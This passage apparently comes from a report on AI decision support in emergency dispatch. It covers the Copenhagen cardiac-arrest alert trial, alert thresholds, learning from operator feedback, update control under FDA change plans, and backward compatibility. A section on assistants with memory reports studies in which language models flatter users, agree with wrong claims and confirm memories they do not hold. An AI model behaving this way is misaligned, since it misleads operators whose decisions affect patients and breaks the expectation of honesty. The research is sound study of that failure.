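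The break-even probability used earlier to choose a default, W / (W + D), applies here too. A centre could use that value directly as its threshold if the model's scores were calibrated, meaning that about 3% of calls scored 0.03 are arrests, but it should not assume that they are. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, and none of the 11 that developed a new model had checked calibration. Without that check, the centre has to run the model on its own past calls and count the errors at each threshold setting.

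The harm from acting wrongly, W, also depends on what the alert asks for. Sending an unneeded ambulance wastes resources, whereas asking "is his chest rising?" takes a few seconds. This is a reason to have two thresholds: a low one for showing a question in the margin of the screen, and a high one for interrupting with a recommendation to send the full response.

The formula leaves out the effect of false alerts on the operator's response to correct ones. Imagine 50 arrests that dispatchers would miss without help. With a low threshold, the assistant flags all 50, but dispatchers have seen so many false alerts that they act on only 15 (30%). With a higher threshold, it flags only 35, but dispatchers act on 21 (60%). Lee and colleagues cite alert fatigue as a reason to care about specificity even for a condition as dangerous as cardiac arrest. A centre would have to measure how quickly dispatchers'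 responses decline as false alerts accumulate, and the Copenhagen trial shows why it cannot assume that dispatchers will act on an alert.

### The Copenhagen trial

The trial followed a promising test on recordings. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, ran the model on 108,607 calls from 2014. It recognised 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls, and its median time to recognition was ten seconds shorter. The model found 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed and missed only 10 that they had found. In the calls that only the model got right, the caller was more often unable to reach the patient, and the dispatcher had less often asked about consciousness.

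The trial then tested whether alerting dispatchers would help. When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random-number program assigned the call to one of two groups. In one, the dispatcher saw a prominent alert. In the other, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not show it. The alert read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they followed it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

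The model flagged 5,847 calls, and the team randomised 5,242 of them. They then excluded 4,588, mainly because the national cardiac arrest registry showed no arrest. They also excluded repeat calls about the same incident, calls forwarded from other services, arrests that ambulance crews witnessed, and calls where someone had already started resuscitation. This left 654 arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 without.

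| Outcome | Alert shown (318) | Alert hidden (336) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In 22 calls, the alert was on the screen but the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and that the service should have given them more training.

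### Did the dispatchers ignore the alerts?

The recognition figures alone don't establish this. The team designed the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points because that was roughly the gap between the model and the dispatchers in the recordings. But that gap covered all arrests, while the trial included only those the model had flagged, which were also easier for people to recognise. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests with alerts hidden. Even if they had followed every alert, they could have gained only 9.5 points, so a ten-point gain was impossible.

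A confidence interval shows which effects remain possible:

difference = 296/318 − 304/336 = 0.931 − 0.905 = 0.026

standard error = √(0.931 × 0.069/318 + 0.905 × 0.095/336) ≈ 0.0214

95% interval = 0.026 ± 1.96 × 0.0214, or about −1.6 to +6.8 percentage points

The data are therefore compatible with a slight loss, no effect, or a gain that would have rescued about 70% of the arrests dispatchers were missing. The central estimate of 2.6 points would be worth having, since it corresponds to about a quarter of the missed arrests. Confirming an effect of that size with the usual 80% power would take about 1,700 arrests in each group, more than five times as many as the trial had. (A plain test on the published counts gives P ≈ .23 instead of .15. One table prints 93.7% for the alerted group, which would fit a denominator of 316, and P is then about .13. The conclusion is the same either way.)

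The timing results are better evidence that dispatchers made little use of the alerts. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, while those who saw none did so an average of 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared. If dispatchers had acted as soon as they saw the alert, most of that 20-second delay should have disappeared. Given the spread of the times, the trial can rule out an average saving of more than about 15 seconds, but a saving of five or ten seconds remains possible.

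Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 flagged arrests, 22 with a visible alert and 32 without. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert would have caught all 54, but would also have sent the full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 calls that were not arrests and had received a lesser response. This would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

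These figures describe the dispatcher's position better than the 18% does. Most correct alerts were for arrests she recognised anyway, and many false ones were for patients who were already getting the full response. An alert could change the response only in the remaining 1,573 calls, and it would have been right in about 54 of them, or 3.4%. A dispatcher who had listened to the caller and decided that the patient was not in arrest therefore had some reason to trust her own judgement.

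Not following the alerts could still be under-reliance. Following every alert would have required about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised, and many services would accept that for a condition in which survival depends on minutes. With the invented weights used earlier, 1 for sending an unneeded ambulance and 30 for failing to send a needed one, the break-even probability of an arrest is 3.2%, so the choice is close. A dispatcher cannot work this out during a call, so the service has to decide whether it wants the extra responses and tell its staff what they must do when they get an alert.

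The alert also gave dispatchers little information. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the tool did not explain its predictions. The alert called for a demanding response on the basis of three words. A simpler step, such as asking about breathing again, might have resolved the doubt in a few seconds, but the trial did not test this.

The trial's design may also have hidden part of the benefit. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they could have learned from earlier alerts and done better on calls where the alert was hidden. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

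### What researchers have tried since

Most later work has again tested models on data from past emergencies. Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues found from January 2021 to August 2026, 11 used structured clinical or dispatch data and five used call audio. Only two were randomised trials, one of them the Copenhagen trial. None of the 11 model-development studies tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

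The results on recordings resemble those that preceded the trial. In *Race against time* (2024), a doctoral thesis, Byrsell reports that a Swedish model recognised 86% of 851 cardiac arrests and dispatchers 84%, with median times of 72 and 94 seconds. For stroke, AAP's *ESOC 2023* reports that a Danish model found 63.0% of cases and call handlers 52.7%. Iversen and colleagues examined 14 strokes that operators had missed, though they did not compare their model with operators overall. The model caught six from the call alone and nine when it also had hospital and prescription records. Fourteen cases are too few to support a conclusion, but missed strokes are the right group to examine, because an alert adds nothing when the operator already suspects a stroke.

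The Norwegian team gives another reason for caution about such comparisons. Operators appeared to recognise 63.4% of strokes when researchers counted only the codes they had entered, but 76.8% when researchers also counted other evidence that operators suspected a stroke. A model can therefore seem to outperform operators partly because the codes don't capture everything they suspected.

In a newer live trial, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues measured what dispatchers did at two Swedish centres between 2021 and 2024 (*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, 2026). The trial covered moments when an ambulance became free and at least two lower-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher discussed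 the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls and could send the ambulance to another patient.

The mark had a large effect on dispatchers' choices and a smaller one on their accuracy. They sent the first ambulance to the model's choice in 80.9% of cases when they could see the mark and in 54.0% when they could not. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of cases with the mark and 62.5% without it (P = .047). Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, and following the model every time would have achieved 72.2%.

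The accuracy result is fragile. The team stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, and they report that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs could change whether the result was significant. More cases had the mark than lacked it, possibly because some dispatchers tried again when the screen showed them nothing. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. These problems are much less of a threat to the finding on behaviour, where the difference was 27 points.

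No study has compared the two designs directly, but several differences could explain why the Swedish dispatchers followed this assistant while those in Copenhagen seemed to make so little use of theirs. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they had a decision to make. An ambulance was going to one of the patients in any case, so following the mark did not require an extra vehicle. They also had more time, and a mark on one of two patients is not a false alarm in the way that a warning about a healthy caller is.

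Compliance may also have declined slowly. Spangler and colleagues estimated that the odds of following the mark fell by about 2% a month, though the trend was not statistically significant (P = .07). If the decline were real, the odds would halve in about three years, so a centre should keep measuring compliance after the first few months.

Training and a system for structuring their questions may also help dispatchers recognise arrests. Byrsell's thesis compares calls before and after Swedish dispatchers received both. The share of arrests recognised, among those that could be recognised from the call, rose from 85% to 92%, and the median time to the first chest compression fell from 240 to 200 seconds. However, the median time to send the ambulance rose from 88 to 110 seconds. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed to these differences.

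Two further projects should provide evidence on alerts during live emergencies, but neither has published live results. The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* describes a study in several Canadian centres that will alternate periods with and without a display showing how likely an arrest is and why. The team will measure recognition, survival, and whether call-takers trust and use the tool. Helse Bergen's Norwegian protocol, *AI-supported decision making in emergency medical calls...*, first runs the model on live calls without showing operators its output (shadow mode), then tests it with operators.

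### Signalling that a case is beyond the assistant

During the Copenhagen trial, a dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell why. The model might have assessed the call and found nothing suspicious, or the trial might have been hiding the alert. Overloaded servers might also have prevented the model from processing the call, as happened with 57,081 of 226,130 calls, about one in four. The experiment required hiding alerts, but an assistant in ordinary service should show the dispatcher why there is no alert.

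Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient is in cardiac arrest. A working model gives no alert in 15% of arrests and 97.4% of other calls, so the absence of an alert multiplies the odds of arrest by 0.15/0.974 and lowers the probability to about 6%. If the model is down, the screen looks the same but the probability is still 30%. Even when the model is working, the true probability is higher than 6% if the model and the dispatcher tend to be misled by the same things, and 6% is already high enough that she should keep asking about breathing.

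Standards for automation address this problem only briefly. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) quotes a NASA requirement that a decision aid notify the operator when a situation exceeds the aid's capability, so that she can supply missing data or try something else. Of the 361 requirements collected from 14 sources, only three dealt with such limits, compared with 49 on decision support in general.

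The assistant needs separate checks on whether it can assess a call, because a low score doesn't show this. A cardiac-arrest model may give a low score to a call about a sprained ankle, and also to a call in a language it cannot process. Some checks are technical, such as whether the audio is complete, the transcription is reliable, and the model supports the caller's language. Others depend on the training data. The Norwegian stroke team had to exclude patients under 18 and calls about pregnancy, childbirth, gynaecology and psychiatry, so a product built on those data should withhold its score for a 15-year-old unless someone has tested it on children.

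Showing the assistant's uncertainty about cases within its competence may not change what people do. In the Swedish trial, the model's choice appeared in red when confidence was high and in orange when it was low. That choice was the sickest patient in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, yet dispatchers followed it almost equally often, in 81.7% and 80.3% of cases.

Ignoring the colour may have made little difference to accuracy. Spangler and colleagues estimated that accuracy would be 71.8% if the model's decision were used in high-confidence cases and the dispatcher's in the rest, about the same as following the model every time. Dispatchers therefore had no clear advantage in the low-confidence cases. The threshold between the colours also put about half of all cases in orange, so orange was a poor sign that a case was unusual. A warning is more useful when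 it is uncommon and when the operator can get information that the model lacks.

For the call about the collapsed father, a useful notice might read "Not assessed: Spanish audio unclear. Ask whether his chest is rising," which gives the reason and a next step. It should appear in a fixed place on the screen, where the call-taker can also see whether the assistant is running, so that it doesn't add to the interruptions the threshold is meant to limit. Lee and colleagues recommend that centres agree on fallback procedures for incomplete audio, system failures, low-confidence predictions and disagreement with the model. In most of these cases the fallback can be the ordinary protocol, provided staff still practise it.

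Some failures will escape every automated check. Lee and colleagues cite a later analysis of the Copenhagen model's errors, which linked missed arrests to language barriers, misleading descriptions of symptoms and reports that the patient was breathing normally. Software can detect an unsupported language, but when a caller says in clear Danish that a gasping man is breathing normally, the transcript is accurate, the score is low and there is no sign of an error. The dispatcher therefore has to check the breathing herself, even when the score is low.

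## Limiting what the assistant learns from operators

A centre can lose control of carefully chosen alert thresholds if the assistant adjusts itself afterwards. When a dispatcher dismisses an alert, the software can record the dismissal and use it to adjust which alerts it shows later. Whether that improves the assistant depends on why she dismissed the alert, and the software usually has no information about her reason.

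### The learning loop

In each cycle of learning from use, the assistant makes a suggestion, the operator responds, the incident reaches an outcome, and the software updates itself. Information about outcomes arrives late or not at all, so designers may be tempted to have the assistant learn from operators' responses alone.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The operator let the suggestion stand | Whether she checked it, and whether it was right |
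| Edit | She read at least part of it and wanted that part different | Whether she agreed with the rest or ran out of time |
| Override | She chose something else | Whether the suggestion was wrong or just impossible to carry out |
| Ignore | She did nothing with it on the screen | Whether she disagreed, had already acted or never saw it |
| Later outcome | What happened to the patient or the crew | What would have happened after a different decision |

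Overrides are easy to misread. A dispatcher who rejects a suggestion to send a second crew because none is free hasn't judged whether the suggestion was right. A one-key answer after the call ("not needed", "none available", "already done") would record her reason, though a tired operator may press the nearest key regardless of the reason.

Outcomes are better evidence, but they are incomplete. If a commander rejects advice to send a crew into a building and everyone stays safe, no one can tell from the record what would have happened inside. Hospitals diagnose only the patients they receive, so a dispatch centre learns least about the callers it did not send an ambulance to, who are the ones harmed when a call is wrongly given a low priority.

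A simple update rule shows why the choice of signal matters. Let q be the assistant's score for one kind of suggestion in one kind of situation, such as a second crew for an elderly person who has fallen. After each case, the software sets

q(new) = q + α(r − q)

where r is 1 if the software counts the case as a success and 0 if it doesn't, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. If r records acceptance, q drifts towards the share of these suggestions that operators accept. If r records verified outcomes, q drifts towards the share that are right. Commercial systems are more complicated, but somebody still has to choose r.

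Suppose α is 0.1, r records acceptance and the score starts at 0.80. During the winter when crews are scarce, one refusal lowers the score to 0.72, and ten in a row lower it to 0.28. If the assistant hides suggestions that score below 0.30, it stops suggesting the second crew. Operators then can't accept that suggestion, so its score is still 0.28 when crews are available again.

### How an assistant can confirm its own mistakes

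Learning from acceptance can also make an assistant look better while decisions get worse. In a hypothetical centre, 70% of the assistant's suggestions are right, and operators accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. As they come to rely on the assistant, they accept 80% of the wrong ones too, which raises the overall acceptance rate from 71% to 80%.

| Of every 100 suggestions | At first | Later |
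|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong and accepted | 15 | 24 |
| Right and rejected | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong and rejected | 15 | 6 |
| Total accepted | 71 | 80 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that are wrong | 21% | 30% |

The suggestions are no better than before, but a system that counts acceptance as success records an improvement from 71% to 80%. Suppose also that operators who reject a wrong suggestion then decide correctly, and that those who reject a right one decide wrongly. Correct decisions then fall from 71 in 100 to 62.

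The responses also lose their value as evidence. At first, 79% of accepted suggestions are right, compared with 48% of rejected ones, so the software can use acceptance as a sign that a suggestion was right. Later, 70% of each group are right, so acceptance no longer helps the software distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

The error becomes self-confirming if the software acts on the rising acceptance rate. It might show well-accepted suggestions more prominently or state more confidence in them. Operators may then check those suggestions less, which raises acceptance again.

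A centre can detect this only by comparing suggestions with outcomes. It would need about 375 verified cases from each period to distinguish a 21% error rate from a 30% error rate with the usual 80% power. A small centre might take months to collect them, while the acceptance figure is available every day and looks excellent.

### Habits, shifts and rare cases

Even operators who check every suggestion can teach an assistant the wrong thing. One dispatcher might take 30% of the night calls and usually skip the second question about breathing. If the assistant drops questions that operators skip, her calls supply 30% of the evidence, and a new colleague may then get a script without the question. Giving each of ten dispatchers equal weight would reduce her share to 10%, but that wouldn't help if the habit is common.

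An assistant that learns separately for each shift can also start giving the shifts different suggestions. If the day shift accepts the second crew 80% of the time and the night shift 20%, the scores drift towards 0.8 and 0.2. With the cut-off at 0.30, only the day shift still sees the suggestion. The same patient then gets a different response at night than during the day, and a dispatcher who swaps shifts may take the missing suggestion to mean that one crew is enough. If there is a good reason for the difference, such as fewer crews at night, the centre should make it a written rule.

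An update can make the assistant worse at handling rare emergencies while raising its overall accuracy, because most calls are routine. For example, an update might raise accuracy from 90% to 91% on 9,980 routine calls but lower it from 80% to 20% on 20 calls about poisoning by an unusual gas. The assistant would get about 100 more routine calls right and 12 more poisonings wrong, and the update would pass a test that measures only overall accuracy.

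### Assistants that remember the user

An assistant built on a language model can adapt without retraining. Many chatbots store earlier conversations, or a short profile of the user, and give this text to the model with each new question. In a control room, a profile might record that a commander prefers to wait before evacuating. The danger is sycophancy, meaning that the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong.

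In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, then had several models give personal advice with and without that history. Adding a profile built from the history increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

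In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Every model got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

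In the same study, the effect was almost the same for high-stakes messages (7.0 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.9), so designers cannot assume that a model will become more independent when the stakes are higher. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% where the writers seemed open to it. A commander giving clipped orders under pressure may well seem closed to disagreement, though nobody has tested this.

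Arguing with the assistant adds to the problem. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that models became more likely to adopt a user's view over ten rounds of objections. It found a further increase when the objections drew heavily on the user's own language and experience, but no significant one with milder personalisation.

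An assistant with memory can also agree that something happened when it didn't. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memory, distinguishes between agreeing with false facts, taking the user's side in moral disputes, and confirming memories that the system doesn't hold. If an incident commander says "we ventilated first at the last chlorine leak" and the assistant has no record of such a leak, it needs to be able to say so. If it agrees and stores the claim, it may cite the invented leak next time. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) addresses this persistent form of agreement in self-improving agents and concludes that their developers should treat memory as part of safe deployment.

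The cause of this tendency is less clear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support in three large sets of human ratings for the common explanation that people reward flattery when they rate answers. The preference for more agreeable answers was often strongest when agreement was appropriate. Automated grading may also contribute. In one experiment, they trained a small model with graders that rewarded values they thought likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the graders rewarded the opposite values. A vendor that trains its assistant to be "supportive" of stressed call-takers should therefore check whether it still corrects them.

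A more agreeable assistant does not necessarily change what people do. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to chatbots with or without personalisation for five days of conversations about relationships, and analysed results from 992 of them. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did, but somewhat more of the plausible ones. The second result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Wrong advice in an emergency is usually plausible, so the plausible-suggestion result deserves a proper test with operators.

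None of these studies involved call-takers or commanders, and vendors have since released newer models. The most useful finding for a buyer is that models differed widely, so a centre should test the exact model it plans to use, with and without memory, on messages in which an operator is confidently wrong.

### An adaptive assistant in a simulated control room

Learning need not depend on operators' approval. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an assistant for a simulated formaldehyde plant that learned from the plant's behaviour. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), then proposed an exact setting for a valve or cooler. Its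 reward was

reward = −Σ |yᵢ − yᵢ*|

where yᵢ is a measured quantity, such as tank pressure, and yᵢ* is its target. The program therefore scored well when the plant returned to its targets, whether or not anyone liked the advice.

The participants were 47 graduate students in chemical engineering, although the paper gives group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. Both groups had procedures on the screen, and one also had the assistant's suggestions. Each student worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, the last of which produced a flood of alarms.

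Students who had the assistant reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported less workload. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The paper is inconsistent on situation awareness, which fell according to its results section but rose according to its abstract and conclusion, so that effect is best treated as unresolved.

The assistant helped less during the flood of alarms, when accuracy fell and reported workload rose among the students who had it. The recommended cooling setting kept swinging up and down, so students who followed it had to make constant, abrupt changes while handling the alarms. Abbas and colleagues say a future version should account for human delay. A program rewarded only for the state of the plant can learn to give advice that would be ideal for a machine but that a person cannot follow.

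The team also built a model that used process data, alarms and mouse clicks to predict which students would fail, and reports 95.8% accuracy for the alarm-flood scenario. They ran the model on recordings after the experiment. During the experiment, the assistant adapted to the plant but not to the student's condition, and it did not learn from students' choices. The study cannot show whether adapting to a student's condition or learning from students' choices helps. Its participants were also students in a simulator, not working operators.

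### Matching an assistant to a decision-maker's priorities

Some decisions have no target value. In a mass-casualty incident, two competent medics can agree on every medical fact and still treat different patients first. Through a programme called In the Moment, DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on assistants that match the person making such decisions. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) describes the company's part in the programme, under an $11.5 million contract.

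Kitware's software uses language models and a set of "Key Decision-Making Attributes" that represent a person's goals and values. It assesses each possible action against these attributes, then recommends one and gives reasons that the medic can challenge. Kitware tested the software on simulated patients with many kinds of injury. Its account of the work gives no results, so it supports the design as an idea, without evidence that medics decide better with the software.

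In an invented example, treatment would raise one casualty's chance of survival from 10% to 40% and another's from 60% to 95%. A medic who wants to save the most lives treats the second casualty, because the gain is 35 points instead of 30. A medic who gives priority to the worst off treats the first. An assistant matched to each medic's priorities would agree with both. One that only maximised survival would keep giving the second medic advice she had good reason to reject, and she might then stop reading its advice altogether, including warnings about facts she had missed.

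The obvious objection to matching is that the assistant no longer offers an independent second opinion. Suppose the medic and the assistant each make a serious error in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If matching leads the assistant to repeat half of the medic's errors, both are wrong in 5% of cases, even though the assistant's error rate is still 10%. Testing the assistant alone would not reveal this increase in shared errors. Jain and colleagues cite a related concern from earlier research, that systems mirroring their users can create echo chambers.

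The objection is strongest when the assistant copies the medic's reading of the facts as well as her priorities. A designer can separate the two by having the assistant estimate each casualty's chances from the vital signs, regardless of who is asking, and apply the medic's priorities only when it ranks the options. The assistant can also add one line when other priorities would change the ranking: "Treating the other casualty first would save slightly more lives on average."

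In civilian emergencies, the emergency service has a better claim than the individual medic to set the assistant's priorities, because a casualty's place in the queue should not depend on which medic is on duty. The assistant would then follow a published triage policy, so a medic who departed from it would get a second opinion, which an assistant matched to the medic's own priorities would not provide.

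### Limits a designer can set

Some rules should stay fixed regardless of what the assistant learns. A separate check can require the assistant always to ask about breathing, or prevent it from ever recommending entry into an unidentified gas, whatever the learned model's output. Abbas and colleagues used such a check. Their assistant showed the learned program's exact setting only if it fell within the expert model's range of reasonable settings, and otherwise showed just the range. Such rules should restrict only the assistant, because the operator may face a case that the rule's author didn't foresee.

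A designer can also let the assistant adapt how it presents advice but not the medical or tactical content. Text size, language and the length of explanations are well suited to this. The order of options is more doubtful, because position and emphasis influence choices. In the Swedish ambulance trial, marking one patient on the screen changed the rate at which dispatchers chose that patient by 27 percentage points. Hiding a suggestion changes the advice itself, even if the software stores the change as a display preference.

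With language models, the separation can be built into the design. One step produces the advice from the incident data alone. A second step uses the operator's profile to rewrite it in the length and language she prefers, and a fixed check confirms that the recommended action is unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may need to restrict or omit profiles when a task calls for correction. The extra steps take time, so a centre would have to measure the delay before using them on live calls.

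Where the assistant may change the advice itself, it should learn from verified outcomes, which for a cardiac-arrest alert means the hospital's or registry's finding. The operator's own code is a weaker substitute, as the Norwegian stroke researchers found when those codes understated how many strokes operators had suspected. If nobody knows the outcome, the software should not update, and it should not treat the missing outcome as a success. The centre also needs to follow up a random sample of calls that received no alert or no ambulance, or the assistant will learn only from cases that someone already took seriously.

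The assistant should stop learning from operators during an incident. It still has to use new facts, such as a report that the gas is chlorine, but it should not change the rules it uses to turn facts into advice. The operator has no time to relearn its behaviour, and nobody yet knows which decisions were right. A total freeze may be too strict for a flood that lasts two weeks, so the centre could allow changes at a planned handover, with the usual approval.

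Before an update reaches operators, the centre can run it in shadow mode on live calls. If the old and new versions disagree on 2% of 50,000 calls, reviewers have 1,000 cases to examine. Shadow mode cannot show how operators will react, and it is poor at finding rare failures. An emergency that happens five times a year has about a two-in-three chance of not occurring during a one-month trial. The centre therefore needs a permanent set of recorded and simulated rare cases that every new version must pass.

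Each update should need approval from a named person who has the authority to refuse it and no stake in the release date. The centre must also be able to return to the previous version (rollback). That requires keeping the old model together with its thresholds, instructions and stored memory, because the old model running with newer memory would not be the same assistant. Staff should practise the rollback before they need it. Operators will have adjusted to the newer version by the time of a rollback, so they need notice of it, as they do of an update.

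### The FDA's change control plan as a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, that combines many of these limits. The manufacturer describes future changes to a device before selling it. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the details for devices that contain AI, and the August 2025 version keeps the same basic structure. The guidance is not binding and may not cover dispatch tools, but a centre can put similar terms into its contract with the vendor.

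A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, which should be few, specific and testable. The second is a protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, tests and release. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The next table applies this to the Copenhagen alert, using invented entries and adding shadow mode, which is not part of the FDA's scheme.

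| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on newer calls to reduce false alerts |
| Outside the plan | Other conditions, new languages, or a change in what the alert tells dispatchers to do |
| Data | Calls with outcomes from the arrest registry; developers cannot see the test calls |
| Acceptance criteria | Specificity of at least 98.4%, and sensitivity no more than 5 points below the original 85.0% |
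| Release | One month in shadow mode, then approval by the medical director |
| If the update fails | Record the failure and keep the current version |
| Rollback | Restore the previous version if missed arrests or technical failures exceed a set limit |

On the calls from the Copenhagen trial, the specificity target would reduce false alerts from about 4,400 to 2,700. The sensitivity margin is harder to choose. Across the trial's 1,110 arrests, a five-point margin could leave 55 more without an alert, while a two-point margin would allow only 22. However, if the new version is as good as the old one, showing that it is within two points would take about 2,000 arrests, compared with about 320 for five points (one-sided 5% test, 80% power). At the trial's rate of roughly 70 eligible arrests a month, the two-point margin would need more than two years of calls, and the five-point margin between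 four and five months. Running both versions on the same recorded calls could shorten this, as long as the developers had not used those calls for training.

Setting the criteria in advance prevents a vendor from choosing whichever measure improved. The FDA also expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Without the comparison to the original, five updates that each lose one percentage point of sensitivity could all pass and together reduce it from 85% to 80%.

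The guidance includes an example similar to an emergency alert. A manufacturer plans to retrain a patient-monitoring alarm to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin. If the new version meets those criteria, the manufacturer may release it. In a variation, the retrained model turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable. The plan did not include prediction or a way to test it, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can offer the feature.

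Another example concerns software that recommends ventilator settings and adapts to individual hospitals. The FDA allows such local changes if the plan explains which local conditions justify them. An emergency centre could apply the same test to differences between shifts. In the example, the manufacturer also can't rely on the plan if it judges the new model against a different reference standard from the one it promised, even though the plan included the change itself. A vendor that replaced registry outcomes with operator acceptance halfway through would likewise be changing its reference standard.

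The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for such updates. An assistant that learns from every acceptance fits this scheme badly, because nobody can list in advance what it will learn from operators' habits. A narrower form could work, in which the software adjusts the alert threshold between two fixed values, using only verified outcomes and never during an incident. Any change beyond those values would go to the medical director.

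## Showing operators what has changed

An update can pass all of a centre's tests and still cause mistakes on its first day, because it may fail on calls where operators have learned to trust the old version.

### When a better assistant makes a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will need to return to hospital. Over a year, she learns she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make wrong decisions about elderly patients.

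Their compatibility score measures how much of the old version's reliability survives an update:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors.

In an invented example, an operator and an assistant handle 100 cases. The assistant's old version is right on 80 of them. The operator has learned exactly which kinds of cases these are and accepts its suggestions on them. She decides the other 20 alone and gets 15 right. The new version is right on 85 cases, but on only 68 of the 80 where she accepts its suggestions, so its compatibility score is 68/80 = 0.85.

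| Cases | Old version right | New version right | Team right before | Team right after, same habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 where she trusts the assistant | 80 | 68 | 80 | 68 |
| 20 where she decides alone | 0 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| All 100 | 80 | 85 | 95 | 83 |

The assistant gets five more cases right, but the team gets twelve fewer right. An ordinary update can cause this. The new version is right 85% of the time in both groups, and the harm comes from its errors in cases the operator no longer checks. The centre could not have predicted this from the accuracy figures alone, because an assistant that goes from 80 right answers to 85 may keep anywhere from 65 to all 80 of the old ones, which would leave the team with between 80 and 95.

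If the operator learned exactly where the new version is right, the team would get about 96 of every 100 cases right, only about one more than before the update. The assistant would get 85 right, and she would get three-quarters of the remaining 15. If she kept her old habits for 100 cases and then changed them all at once, the team would need almost 1,000 more cases to make up the loss.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with online workers in a game where an assistant called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. Workers could profit only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers were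 given a version that was right 85% of the time. When the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares, scores improved. When it failed on new kinds of object, workers did worse than those who kept the old version.

The workers found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. Emergency operators often don't find out, so they would probably take longer to adjust.

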